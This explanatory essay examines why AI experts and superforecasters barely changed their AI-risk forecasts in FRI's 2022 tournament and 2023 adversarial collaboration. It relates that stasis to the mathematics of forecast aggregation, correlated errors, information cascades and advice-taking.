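# When AI Experts and Forecasters Debate and Barely Move: Failure of Reasoning or Protection Against Herding?

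## What happened when AI experts and forecasters debated AI risk?

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, or ruin civilization beyond recovery, before the end of this century. Others who have studied the question think the chance is close to zero. There are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a probability, so estimates depend on people's judgment. Two obvious groups to ask are AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. The two groups give very different answers. In 2022, and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, brought both groups together, paid them to argue for weeks or months, and compared their forecasts before and after. Few participants changed their minds by much.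 This is belief stasis, meaning little or no change in forecasts after people have exchanged estimates and arguments.

This can look like a failure of reasoning. Suppose one careful person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and another puts it at 0.1%. At least one of them is far off, and neither can assume it's the other. Each has presumably read and thought of things the other hasn't, so months of talk ought to shift them. If it doesn't, the natural suspicion is that they spent the time defending their positions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their paper on the 2022 exchange, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) lean towards a similar explanation, that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought.

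More charitably, a panelist who listens to the others and then keeps her own forecast may be protecting the independence of the panel's errors. Errors are independent when they are uncorrelated. Asking many people helps in that case because an error in one direction tends to cancel an error in the other. Panels that reach agreement often do so because people give way to the majority or to whoever sounds most certain, and twenty people who have copied one another know little more than one person does.

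### Forecasts, scores and convergence

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) to a claim that will turn out true or false by some date. A common score for a forecast is its squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A person who believes the chance is q and announces p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). That is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by announcing what she believes.

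Scoring forecasts by their squared error works less well for rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction at 3% and another at 0.38%. If humanity survives, they score 0.0009 and 0.00001. If it doesn't, they score about 0.94 and 0.99. Either way, a single outcome barely separates their scores, although one forecaster thinks the danger is about eight times as large as the other does. For a question about the year 2100, even that feedback is decades away.

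A combined forecast is a single number calculated from a panel's forecasts, such as their mean or median. Combining forecasts often improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the tournament questions that have since resolved, taking the median improved on individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation.

Each panelist gives a private forecast before an exchange, without having seen anyone else's, and a revised forecast afterwards. Convergence is a fall in the spread of the panel's forecasts, whatever caused it and whether or not accuracy improved. A panelist conforms when she changes her forecast because others hold a different one, and not because of their reasons or evidence. She herds when she moves towards other people's forecasts by more than the information in them warrants. A newcomer to AI who drops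 her first guess because thirty well-informed people think otherwise has conformed, but she may have moved by the right amount, in which case she hasn't herded. A panel can also converge without conformity or herding, if everyone reads the same news and draws the same lesson from it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 debate was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October. It drew 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. Everyone had to forecast the chance of a catastrophe or human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years,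 and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

The organizers collected forecasts in four stages. First, participants forecast privately. Then they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to work through the questions together, and participants revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and updated once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

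The organizers rewarded persuasion with cash prizes for the forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Accuracy was harder to reward because some questions wouldn't be settled until 2100. For questions that ran past 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning higher scores the closer those predictions came. The payments gave forecasters no direct reason to conform, since someone with an unusual view about 2100 lost nothing by holding it as long as she knew that others didn't share it.

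By the end of the debate, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. These figures come from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which people can estimate from a historical rate, at roughly 0.004%, so the experts weren't more pessimistic about every risk.

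Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, gave the groups' private medians in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The AI experts started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The experts then halved their estimate, and the superforecasters also lowered theirs, moving slightly further from the experts' original position. The gap between the groups fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio of their estimates fell from 12:1 to about 8:1.

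Whether that counts as stasis depends largely on the measure. A group that halves its estimate of the chance of human extinction appears to have moved, but Karger still thinks there wasn't much convergence. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount on a conventional test, but that test treats the forecasts as independent, and forecasts from people on the same team are not. Karger also allows that news during those months may have moved the experts as much as the superforecasters did. He and his colleagues conclude in their paper that neither side materially changed the other's views.

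One reader, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the experts' first median includes people who later quit, some of the drop from 6% to 3% could come from people leaving rather than changing their minds.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger described a recurring exchange in which an expert would base a forecast on the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two would make no further progress. On other questions, someone would point out a forgotten fact, and another participant would thank them and update. Some participants complained in comments under the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast,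 but often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed anyone's beliefs, and kept wanting to set up a call.

### The adversarial collaboration

These complaints suggested that the result came about simply because the two sides had never properly engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants might not have encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. FRI designed its next project partly to test this explanation.

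That project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. It ran through April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps of eleven people each. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned camp were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

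The organizers picked participants because they disagreed strongly. The skeptics had already been through one long exchange about AI risk and put the risk below 1% afterward, so they were unlikely to include anyone easily persuaded by the case for concern. This selection probably explains part of why participants' views barely changed during the debate.

But the participants engaged substantially. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics got a reading list that began with a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarize the other's views. FRI staff moderated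 about 35 of these calls. The participants and staff also came up with some 250 candidate cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast on the main question.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

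| Camp | | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| | Highest | 3% | 2% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| | Lowest | 4% | 2.4% |

The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, and the skeptics' median rose by almost nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence, which slightly overstates the skeptics' movement, since their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. They seem to have been making small adjustments in no common direction. The concerned group was more consistent, with six members lowering their forecasts and none raising them.

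Judging by the reasons they gave, the skeptics' arguments were mostly not why members of the concerned camp lowered their forecasts. Three of the six credited the response of politicians and the public to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, which had just come out. One of these three dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the others, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no explanation. The debate may still have had some influence. Another of the three who cited policy moved from 21% to 18% and attributed the change to "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which eight weeks of arguing about AI risk might well have prompted.

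The panel's combined forecast also fell, though its value depends heavily on how the forecasts are combined. The mean of all 22 forecasts fell from about 14.5% to about 12%, and the median fell from 3.5% to 2.2%. Because the two camps are so far apart, the median lies in the gap between them and depends only on the forecasts of the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned camp.

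At the end, the organizers asked each participant for the best arguments on both sides. The arguments skeptics gave for the concerned position closely matched those the concerned camp gave, and vice versa. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that a lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement. I would consider it weaker than moderate, because listing an opponent's arguments is fairly easy.

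They acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding may exist and may take longer to reach. Several participants thought the other camp still misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. But Karger said in his interview that he saw no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000.

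The two camps were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant gave 40%. So after eight weeks, the camps still disagreed widely about what AI will do by 2100, but they agreed that it could eventually go very badly.

Scholars in other fields who have tried adversarial collaboration also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. These are self-reports with no forecasts to check them against, so they compare only loosely with the results from FRI's panel. Still, they give little reason to think that debates about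 AI risk are unusual in leaving opponents unconvinced.

### Later panels

The tournament closed before the public had seen GPT-4, and the collaboration ended in May 2023, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what the same people would say today. Newer panels include the 272 AI experts who rated 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026). In a Delphi study, anonymous panelists forecast, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise over several rounds.

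The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In mid-2026 it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*), and a later wave asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). A repeated survey can track how forecasts change as AI does. The 2022 and 2023 exchanges remain valuable for studying how arguments between opponents affect forecasts, because they include forecasts from before and after the argument and, for the smaller panel, people's reasons for changing their forecasts.

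How far such panels moved is very weak evidence of how well they reasoned. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Her forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later, and a 10% chance of ending at 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% and reasons flawlessly should therefore expect at least a 90% chance of finishing the debate at 1% or below, which is also where a skeptic who ignored every argument would finish. The concerned camp's drop from 25% to 20% is just as hard to interpret, because good arguments, a wish to meet the other side partway, or two months of encouraging news about regulation could each have produced the same medians.

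## When does disagreement make a panel's combined forecast more accurate?

The case for keeping one's own forecast rests on the arithmetic of averages. When panelists disagree, the mean of their forecasts has less error than the individual forecasts have on average, and the difference equals the amount of disagreement.

To see why, call the forecasts p₁ to pₙ, their mean m, and the target t. For a yes/no question, t can be the outcome, 1 or 0. It can also be the probability that someone with all the panel's evidence would give, which is more useful for a question about 2100. Each panelist's error splits into two parts:

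pᵢ − t = (pᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (pᵢ − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − t). Now average over the panel. The last term disappears, because distances above and below a mean cancel out. Moving one term across leaves

(m − t)² = average of (pᵢ − t)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

So the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the panelists minus the variance of their forecasts.

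Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. The social scientist Scott Page applies it to people in *Leveraging Diversity* and calls it the diversity prediction theorem. His example uses guesses of an ox's weight that Francis Galton collected at a country fair. The average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the mean guess was 0.6. In pounds, a typical guess was off by about 54 and the mean guess by less than one.

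Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that forecasts of yes/no questions work the same way. Suppose four people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.25, which average 0.115. The mean forecast is 30%, and its squared error is 0.09, which equals the average squared error of 0.115 minus the variance of the forecasts, 0.025. The table compares this panel with three altered versions, still assuming that the event doesn't happen.

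| Panel | Mean forecast | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% | 30% | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| All four adopt the mean | 30% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| All move halfway to 50% | 40% | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.160 |
| A fifth person joins and says 100% | 44% | 0.292 | 0.098 | 0.194 |

A variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the panelists' average squared error. The mean can easily do worse than the best panelist, though. The person who said 10% had a squared error of only 0.01, but nobody could have known beforehand that she would be the most accurate. The median, unlike the mean, can do worse than the panelists' average. If three people say 0%, 0% and 60% and the event happens, the median's squared error is 1, while the panelists' average is 0.72. This matters for AI risk forecasts because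 their headline figures are usually medians.

Disagreement makes a combined forecast more accurate when the people who disagree are about as accurate as everyone else and make different mistakes. In the last row of the table, adding someone who is certain of the wrong answer roughly quadruples the variance but raises the average error by more, so the mean forecast gets worse. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, a critique of Page's work, objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in his theorem. Krogh and Vedelsby want their networks to disagree as much as possible, but only if the individual errors don't grow.

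### Convergence without loss

Suppose the four forecasters talk and all adopt 30%. The mean is still 30%, so its error is still 0.09. The average panelist's error falls to 0.09 as well, so this kind of convergence helps the individuals without making the combined forecast less accurate.

The spread of a panel's forecasts has no value on its own, which weakens the case for panelists keeping their forecasts fixed to preserve it. Discussion harms the panel when it moves the mean forecast away from the truth, gives a few people most of the weight, stops people from contributing what they privately know, or hides how uncertain the panel is.

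In the third row of the table, everyone moves halfway towards the person who said 50%. The mean rises to 40%, and because the event didn't happen, its squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. If the event had happened, the same move would have reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.36. Whether the others were right to move depends on whether the person at 50% knew something they didn't or just talked more.

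It is also too early to tell whether the 2023 collaboration's mean forecast became more accurate when it fell from about 14.5% to 12%. The change will have lowered the mean's squared error from 0.021 to 0.015 if no catastrophe happens by 2100, and raised it from 0.73 to 0.77 if one does. For now, people's reasons for making the change are the only basis for judging it.

Convergence can also hide error that was visible before. The panelists' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts, so it must be at least as large as the variance, which anyone can calculate without knowing the right answer. At the start of the collaboration, the two camps' means were 28.4% and 0.54%. That gap alone gives the 22 forecasts a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 14 percentage points. The panelists' root-mean-square error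 was therefore at least about 14 points, whatever the right probability was. If they had all settled on 14.5% to be polite, their combined forecast would have been exactly as good as before, but readers would have had no sign that anyone was badly wrong.

When panelists' forecasts are far apart, some of them must be far off, but close agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that neural networks can agree and still have large errors, and that a strongly biased group of networks will tend to agree because its members have learned nearly the same thing.

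### Correlated errors and shared bias

Everything so far concerns a single question. How a panel does over many questions depends on how its members' errors go together. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. For now, suppose also that nobody is too high or too low on average. The sum of n errors has variance nσ², from the forecasters taken singly, plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean's error:

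σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n, so the average of twenty forecasts has one-twentieth the variance of a single forecast. In general, averaging n correlated forecasts reduces the variance as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twenty forecasts with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about three, independent forecasts.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
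|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Enlarging a panel soon adds little accuracy. If forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r = 0.3, going from 20 people to 100 adds the equivalent of about a quarter of one independent forecaster. Adding a few people who make different mistakes would improve the combined forecast far more.

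Errors can be correlated even if the panelists never speak to each other. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people who decide separately often rely on the same information or process it in similar ways. In their simulations, combining human and machine decisions can beat both the machine alone and a majority vote of humans, but not when the humans and machines make nearly identical decisions.

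Aitchison and colleagues found something similar with AI forecasters. They took five systems and 113 yes/no questions that resolved in mid-2025, and tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the systems, with at most three from any one of them. The best team used four systems. Grok 4 ranked third when forecasting alone, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts resembled the others' least. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers picked the best team and measured it on the same questions, without confidence intervals, so the exact point differences don't mean much.

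Discussion usually affects both σ² and r, and it can make every panelist more accurate while making the combined forecast less accurate. For example, if twenty forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If discussion reduces each forecaster's standard deviation to 8 points but raises the correlation to 0.4 because everyone now relies on the same few arguments, the standard deviation of the mean's error rises to 5.2 points. With arguments good enough to reduce each forecaster's standard deviation to 5 points, it would instead fall to 3.3 points, despite the higher correlation.

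Correlation among revised forecasts therefore does not test for harm any better than a loss of spread does. If all twenty panelists adopt the mean, their errors become perfectly correlated, but the standard deviation of each person's error falls to 3.8 points, and that of the mean's error stays at 3.8.

Averaging does nothing about a bias that everyone shares. Page gives the expected squared error of a mean as

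(average bias)² + (average variance) / n + (average covariance) × (n − 1) / n

where covariance measures how far two people's errors move together. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* breaks down the error of averaged machine-learning models in the same way. Only the variance term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Suppose everyone is 10 points too high on average, with independent errors of 10 points on top of that. One forecaster's typical error is about 14 points. For the mean of twenty it is 10.2, and for the mean of a thousand it is 10.0. The thousand would also disagree with one another in the ordinary way, and nothing in their disagreement would reveal the bias.

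Opposite biases cancel, which may be the best reason to include both camps on an AI risk panel. If people who work on AI safety tend to overestimate the danger and people known for forecasting short-run questions tend to underestimate it, the average bias is smaller than either camp's. How much smaller depends on how many people come from each camp. The 2023 collaboration's organizers chose an even split, and a panel of fifteen and seven would have produced a quite different mean from the same opinions.

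### How repeated averaging shifts the weight

A panel whose members start with independent errors can lose much of the benefit of averaging their estimates if they talk first. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest model of this in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces her estimate with a weighted average of her own and other people's, using weights that never change. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, presents this as a rule of thumb that people might follow when proper inference is too hard. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person gives her own estimate some weight, all the estimates converge to a single number. That number is a weighted average of the initial estimates, often with unequal weights.

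Suppose one member of a panel of twenty, the hub, talks to everybody, and the other nineteen talk only to the hub. Each member takes a simple average of her own estimate and those she hears. The hub begins at 50% and the others at 10%, so the mean of the panel's private forecasts is 12%.

In the first round, the hub averages all twenty estimates and moves to 12%, while each of the others averages its own 10% with the hub's 50% and moves to 30%. In the next round, the hub rises to 29% and the others fall to 21%. The swings get smaller until the panel settles at about 24%, twice its initial mean.

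The hub ended up with about 34% of the weight; an equal share would have been 5%. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study this model in large groups. When links run both ways and people weigh all their contacts equally, each person's influence is proportional to their number of links. Counting each person's link to themselves, the hub has 20 links and each of the other 19 people has two, so the hub's share is 20 out of 58.

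People in this model don't notice when information is repeated. When the hub passes on an average that already includes Maria's opinion, she treats it as new evidence and counts her own opinion again.

If the forecasters' errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of the final estimate is σ² times the sum of everyone's squared share of the weight. That sum is 0.14 here, so the twenty forecasters' estimate is only about as accurate as an equally weighted average of seven. Adding more people hardly helps if they too talk only to the hub, because the hub's share never falls below a third. In Golub and Jackson's model, a growing crowd's estimate converges to the truth only if the share of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

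Unequal weight is fine if it goes to the people who know more. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) shows that when errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to each person's error variance. Someone whose variance is a quarter of everybody else's should count four times as much. The hub's weight is a problem because she got it by having more conversations rather than by knowing more.

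A forecaster can also gain influence over the group's consensus by moving less. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) models a group in which each person chooses how much weight to keep on her own current opinion. If she keeps a fraction z, her share of the final consensus is proportional to 1/(1 − z), other things being equal. A person who keeps 90% therefore has five times the influence of a similarly placed person who keeps 50%. If one person never moves and everyone else continues to average, the whole group ends up at her forecast.

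This complicates the idea that sticking to one's forecast protects the panel. If everyone does it, the private forecasts survive and an organizer can weigh them equally, but if only three people do it on an otherwise agreeable panel, those three may decide the result. Como and colleagues find that the group reaches the best available weighting when people adjust their self-confidence to make their own final estimates as accurate as possible. But that requires people to know how reliable they and the others are, which is much of what the two camps on AI risk disagree about.

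The AI panelists weren't following DeGroot's rule with much weight on their opponents' forecasts. Repeated averaging would have pulled the camps steadily together, but their means were still 23 points apart after eight weeks. The danger the model describes applies to panels whose members do move toward each other's views. Experiments on social influence can measure how often people in groups do this.

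### Information cascades

DeGroot's forecasters make a mistake when they count the same opinion twice. A group can also waste what its members know without anyone making a mistake, as Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed the same thing. An information cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to copy the people before her regardless of her own evidence.

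The usual illustration uses an urn, and The Noisy Channel's *information cascades revisited* (2012) quotes a textbook version. The urn is equally likely to hold two red marbles and one blue, or two blue and one red. People take turns drawing a marble, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing a guess about which color is in the majority. Each draw has a two-in-three chance of matching the majority color.

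Ana goes first, draws red and says red. Ben knows from her guess what she drew. If he also draws red, he says red. If he draws blue, the two marbles cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ben says red, and then Carla draws blue. If the urn is mostly red, the chance that Ana and Ben would both say red is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), or 5/9. If it's mostly blue, the chance is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 2/9. Their guesses make the odds 5 to 2 in favor of red. Carla's blue marble is twice as likely to come from a mostly blue urn, which halves the odds to 5 to 4. A mostly red urn is still more likely, at 56%, so Carla says red.

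Carla would have said red whichever color she drew, so the next person learns nothing from her guess. Dan is therefore in the same position Carla was in, and so is everyone after him. Even if a thousand people say red, the only evidence behind their guesses is what Ana and Ben supplied.

If each marble's color indicates the right answer two times in three, the formula in the 1992 paper gives a 5/7 chance that the group ends in a correct cascade and a 2/7 chance that it ends in a wrong one. People late in the line are therefore right 71% of the time, compared with 67% if they had ignored everyone else. If 21 people had written down their own marble's color before anyone spoke, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

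Carla was right to follow the others, because doing so gave her a 56% chance of being correct, while following her own marble would have given her 44%. But her choice hid her evidence from everyone who chose after her. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that people who see only one another's choices gain less than half the accuracy they could gain by seeing one another's evidence. With these marbles, they gain a seventh of that accuracy.

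A little stubbornness helps in this setting. Suppose that people whose evidence is evenly balanced go with their own marble instead of tossing a coin. This doesn't make them less accurate, since both colors are equally likely given their evidence. A wrong cascade then needs two misleading marbles in a row. Lecture slides from Jackson State University (2015) put the chance that the first two people draw them at 1/9, however many people take part. Counting cascades that start later, the chance of ending in a wrong one is 1/5, compared with 2/7 when they toss a coin. The survey makes the same point about overconfidence, since someone who slightly overrates her own evidence reveals more of it to everyone after her.

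A respected first speaker makes the group less accurate. If Ana's marbles were right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%, Ben and all the others would defer to her at once. The group would then be right 68% of the time, down from 71% when Ana's marbles were no more accurate than anyone else's. The survey mentions that judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, an order that keeps junior judges from simply following senior ones.

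Cascades also break easily. Once Ana and Ben have both said red, showing everyone a single blue marble is enough for the next person who draws blue to say blue. People who know they're in a cascade should therefore be quick to respond to new evidence, however many others seem to agree with them.

AI risk panels are less exposed to cascades than a line of people at an urn, because their members report probabilities. If Ana and Ben had announced probabilities, Ana would have said 67%, and Ben would have said 80% after drawing red or 50% after drawing blue. After two red marbles, Carla would have said 89% if she drew red and 67% if she drew blue, so everyone after her could have worked out what she drew. This is why finely graded reports usually prevent cascades. Banerjee's model is an exception because people in it choose a point on a continuous scale but earn a reward only for hitting the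 target exactly, so copying someone who may have found it is better than choosing a point nearby.

Later deference also could not affect the private forecasts in FRI's two exchanges. Open letters about AI risk have neither protection. When a researcher signs one after seeing who else has signed, the next reader can't tell how much her decision was based on her own evidence.

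## Is it a reasoning error to hold still after hearing well-informed opponents?

People who hear someone else's estimate usually move towards it by less than they should, which is the best reason to think that unmoved panelists are making a mistake. Psychologists study this by asking a participant to estimate something, showing her an adviser's estimate, and letting her revise her own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that she covers:

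weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, and someone who meets the adviser halfway gives it 0.5.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found in three studies that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions, a habit they call egocentric discounting. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much accuracy people lose by doing this. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, saw another student's estimate of each, and could then revise their own. They earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, but the students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27. Yaniv used the correct dates to calculate the weights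 that would have made the final answers most accurate, and these averaged 0.44.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. On average, people moved their estimates 37% of the way towards the advice when they knew nothing special about the adviser, and 48% when the adviser sounded good. They still moved 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice.

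### When two estimates fall on either side of the truth

One of Yaniv's questions was when the Suez Canal opened. In his illustration, the participant says 1905 and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the participant is 36 years too late and the adviser 39 years too early. The average of their two answers is 1867.5, off by a year and a half. A participant who gave the advice the typical weight of 0.27 would end up at about 1885, off by 16 years.

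Averaging works so well here because the two estimates bracket the truth, so their errors partly cancel. If the adviser had said 1885, both estimates would have been too late, and their midpoint, 1895, would have been off by 26 years, the average of their two errors. Averaging therefore beats the average person when the estimates bracket the truth and does equally well when they don't. But in the experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, participants commonly thought that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average person, though fewer made this mistake when the bracketing was easy to see.

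A small move toward an opponent's estimate brings much of the benefit of a larger one. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the other's estimate a weight of w multiplies a person's error variance by (1 − w)² + w².

| Weight of advice | Remaining error variance | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.27 | 61% | 79% |
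| 0.50 | 50% | 100% |

This fits what Yaniv found. Seeing advice reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Giving the advice 0.17 more weight on every question would have improved their accuracy by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. So people get most of the benefit of advice by moving part of the way toward it, and they miss that benefit if they refuse to move.

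### How much weight did the AI risk camps give each other?

The same formula roughly measures how far each camp moved in the 2023 collaboration. The concerned camp's median moved 5 percentage points toward the skeptics' across a gap of 24.9, a weight of 0.20. The skeptics' median moved 0.02 points toward the concerned camp's, a weight of less than 0.001.

Percentage points exaggerate this contrast, because a skeptic can double her forecast and hardly seem to move. An alternative is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 18%. The skeptics' median moved about 3% of the distance to the other camp's, and the concerned camp's moved about 5%. Both camps moved much less than Bailey and colleagues' participants did towards advisers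 who sounded unreliable. These figures may still overstate the camps' influence on each other, since most of the concerned participants who moved gave other reasons.

Expertise and the distance between estimates may explain some of this. In a second study, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each participant's own estimate. The better-informed half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17. The less-informed half gave distant advice a weight of 0.49. Participants in the AI collaboration were well informed and their opponents' estimates were very far from their own, so one would expect low weights based on this study.

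That doesn't make such low weights correct. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) consider a person with a single adviser and apply the rule that each opinion's weight should be inversely proportional to its error variance. When the two people's errors are independent and unbiased, a 3% weight on the adviser's opinion is right only if the adviser's error variance is about 30 times the person's own, which means a typical error five to six times as large. A skeptic may believe this about the concerned camp, but the belief needs a lot of support.

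Overrating oneself also reduces accuracy less than ignoring advice does. Suppose someone believes that her error variance is a third of her adviser's when they're equally accurate. She gives the advice a weight of 25% and still reduces her error variance by 37.5%, compared with 50% if she had averaged the two estimates.

Bednarik and Schultze also discuss Jack Soll and Richard Larrick's 2009 comparison of averaging two estimates with choosing the one that seems better. Averaging is usually more accurate, but choosing works better if one person is much better and it's easy to tell who, especially if both share a bias. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, people chose one estimate in nearly half of cases and averaged in only about a fifth. It's hard to tell who is better at forecasting AI risk. The superforecasters have excellent records on short-run questions and the concerned camp knows more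 about AI, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

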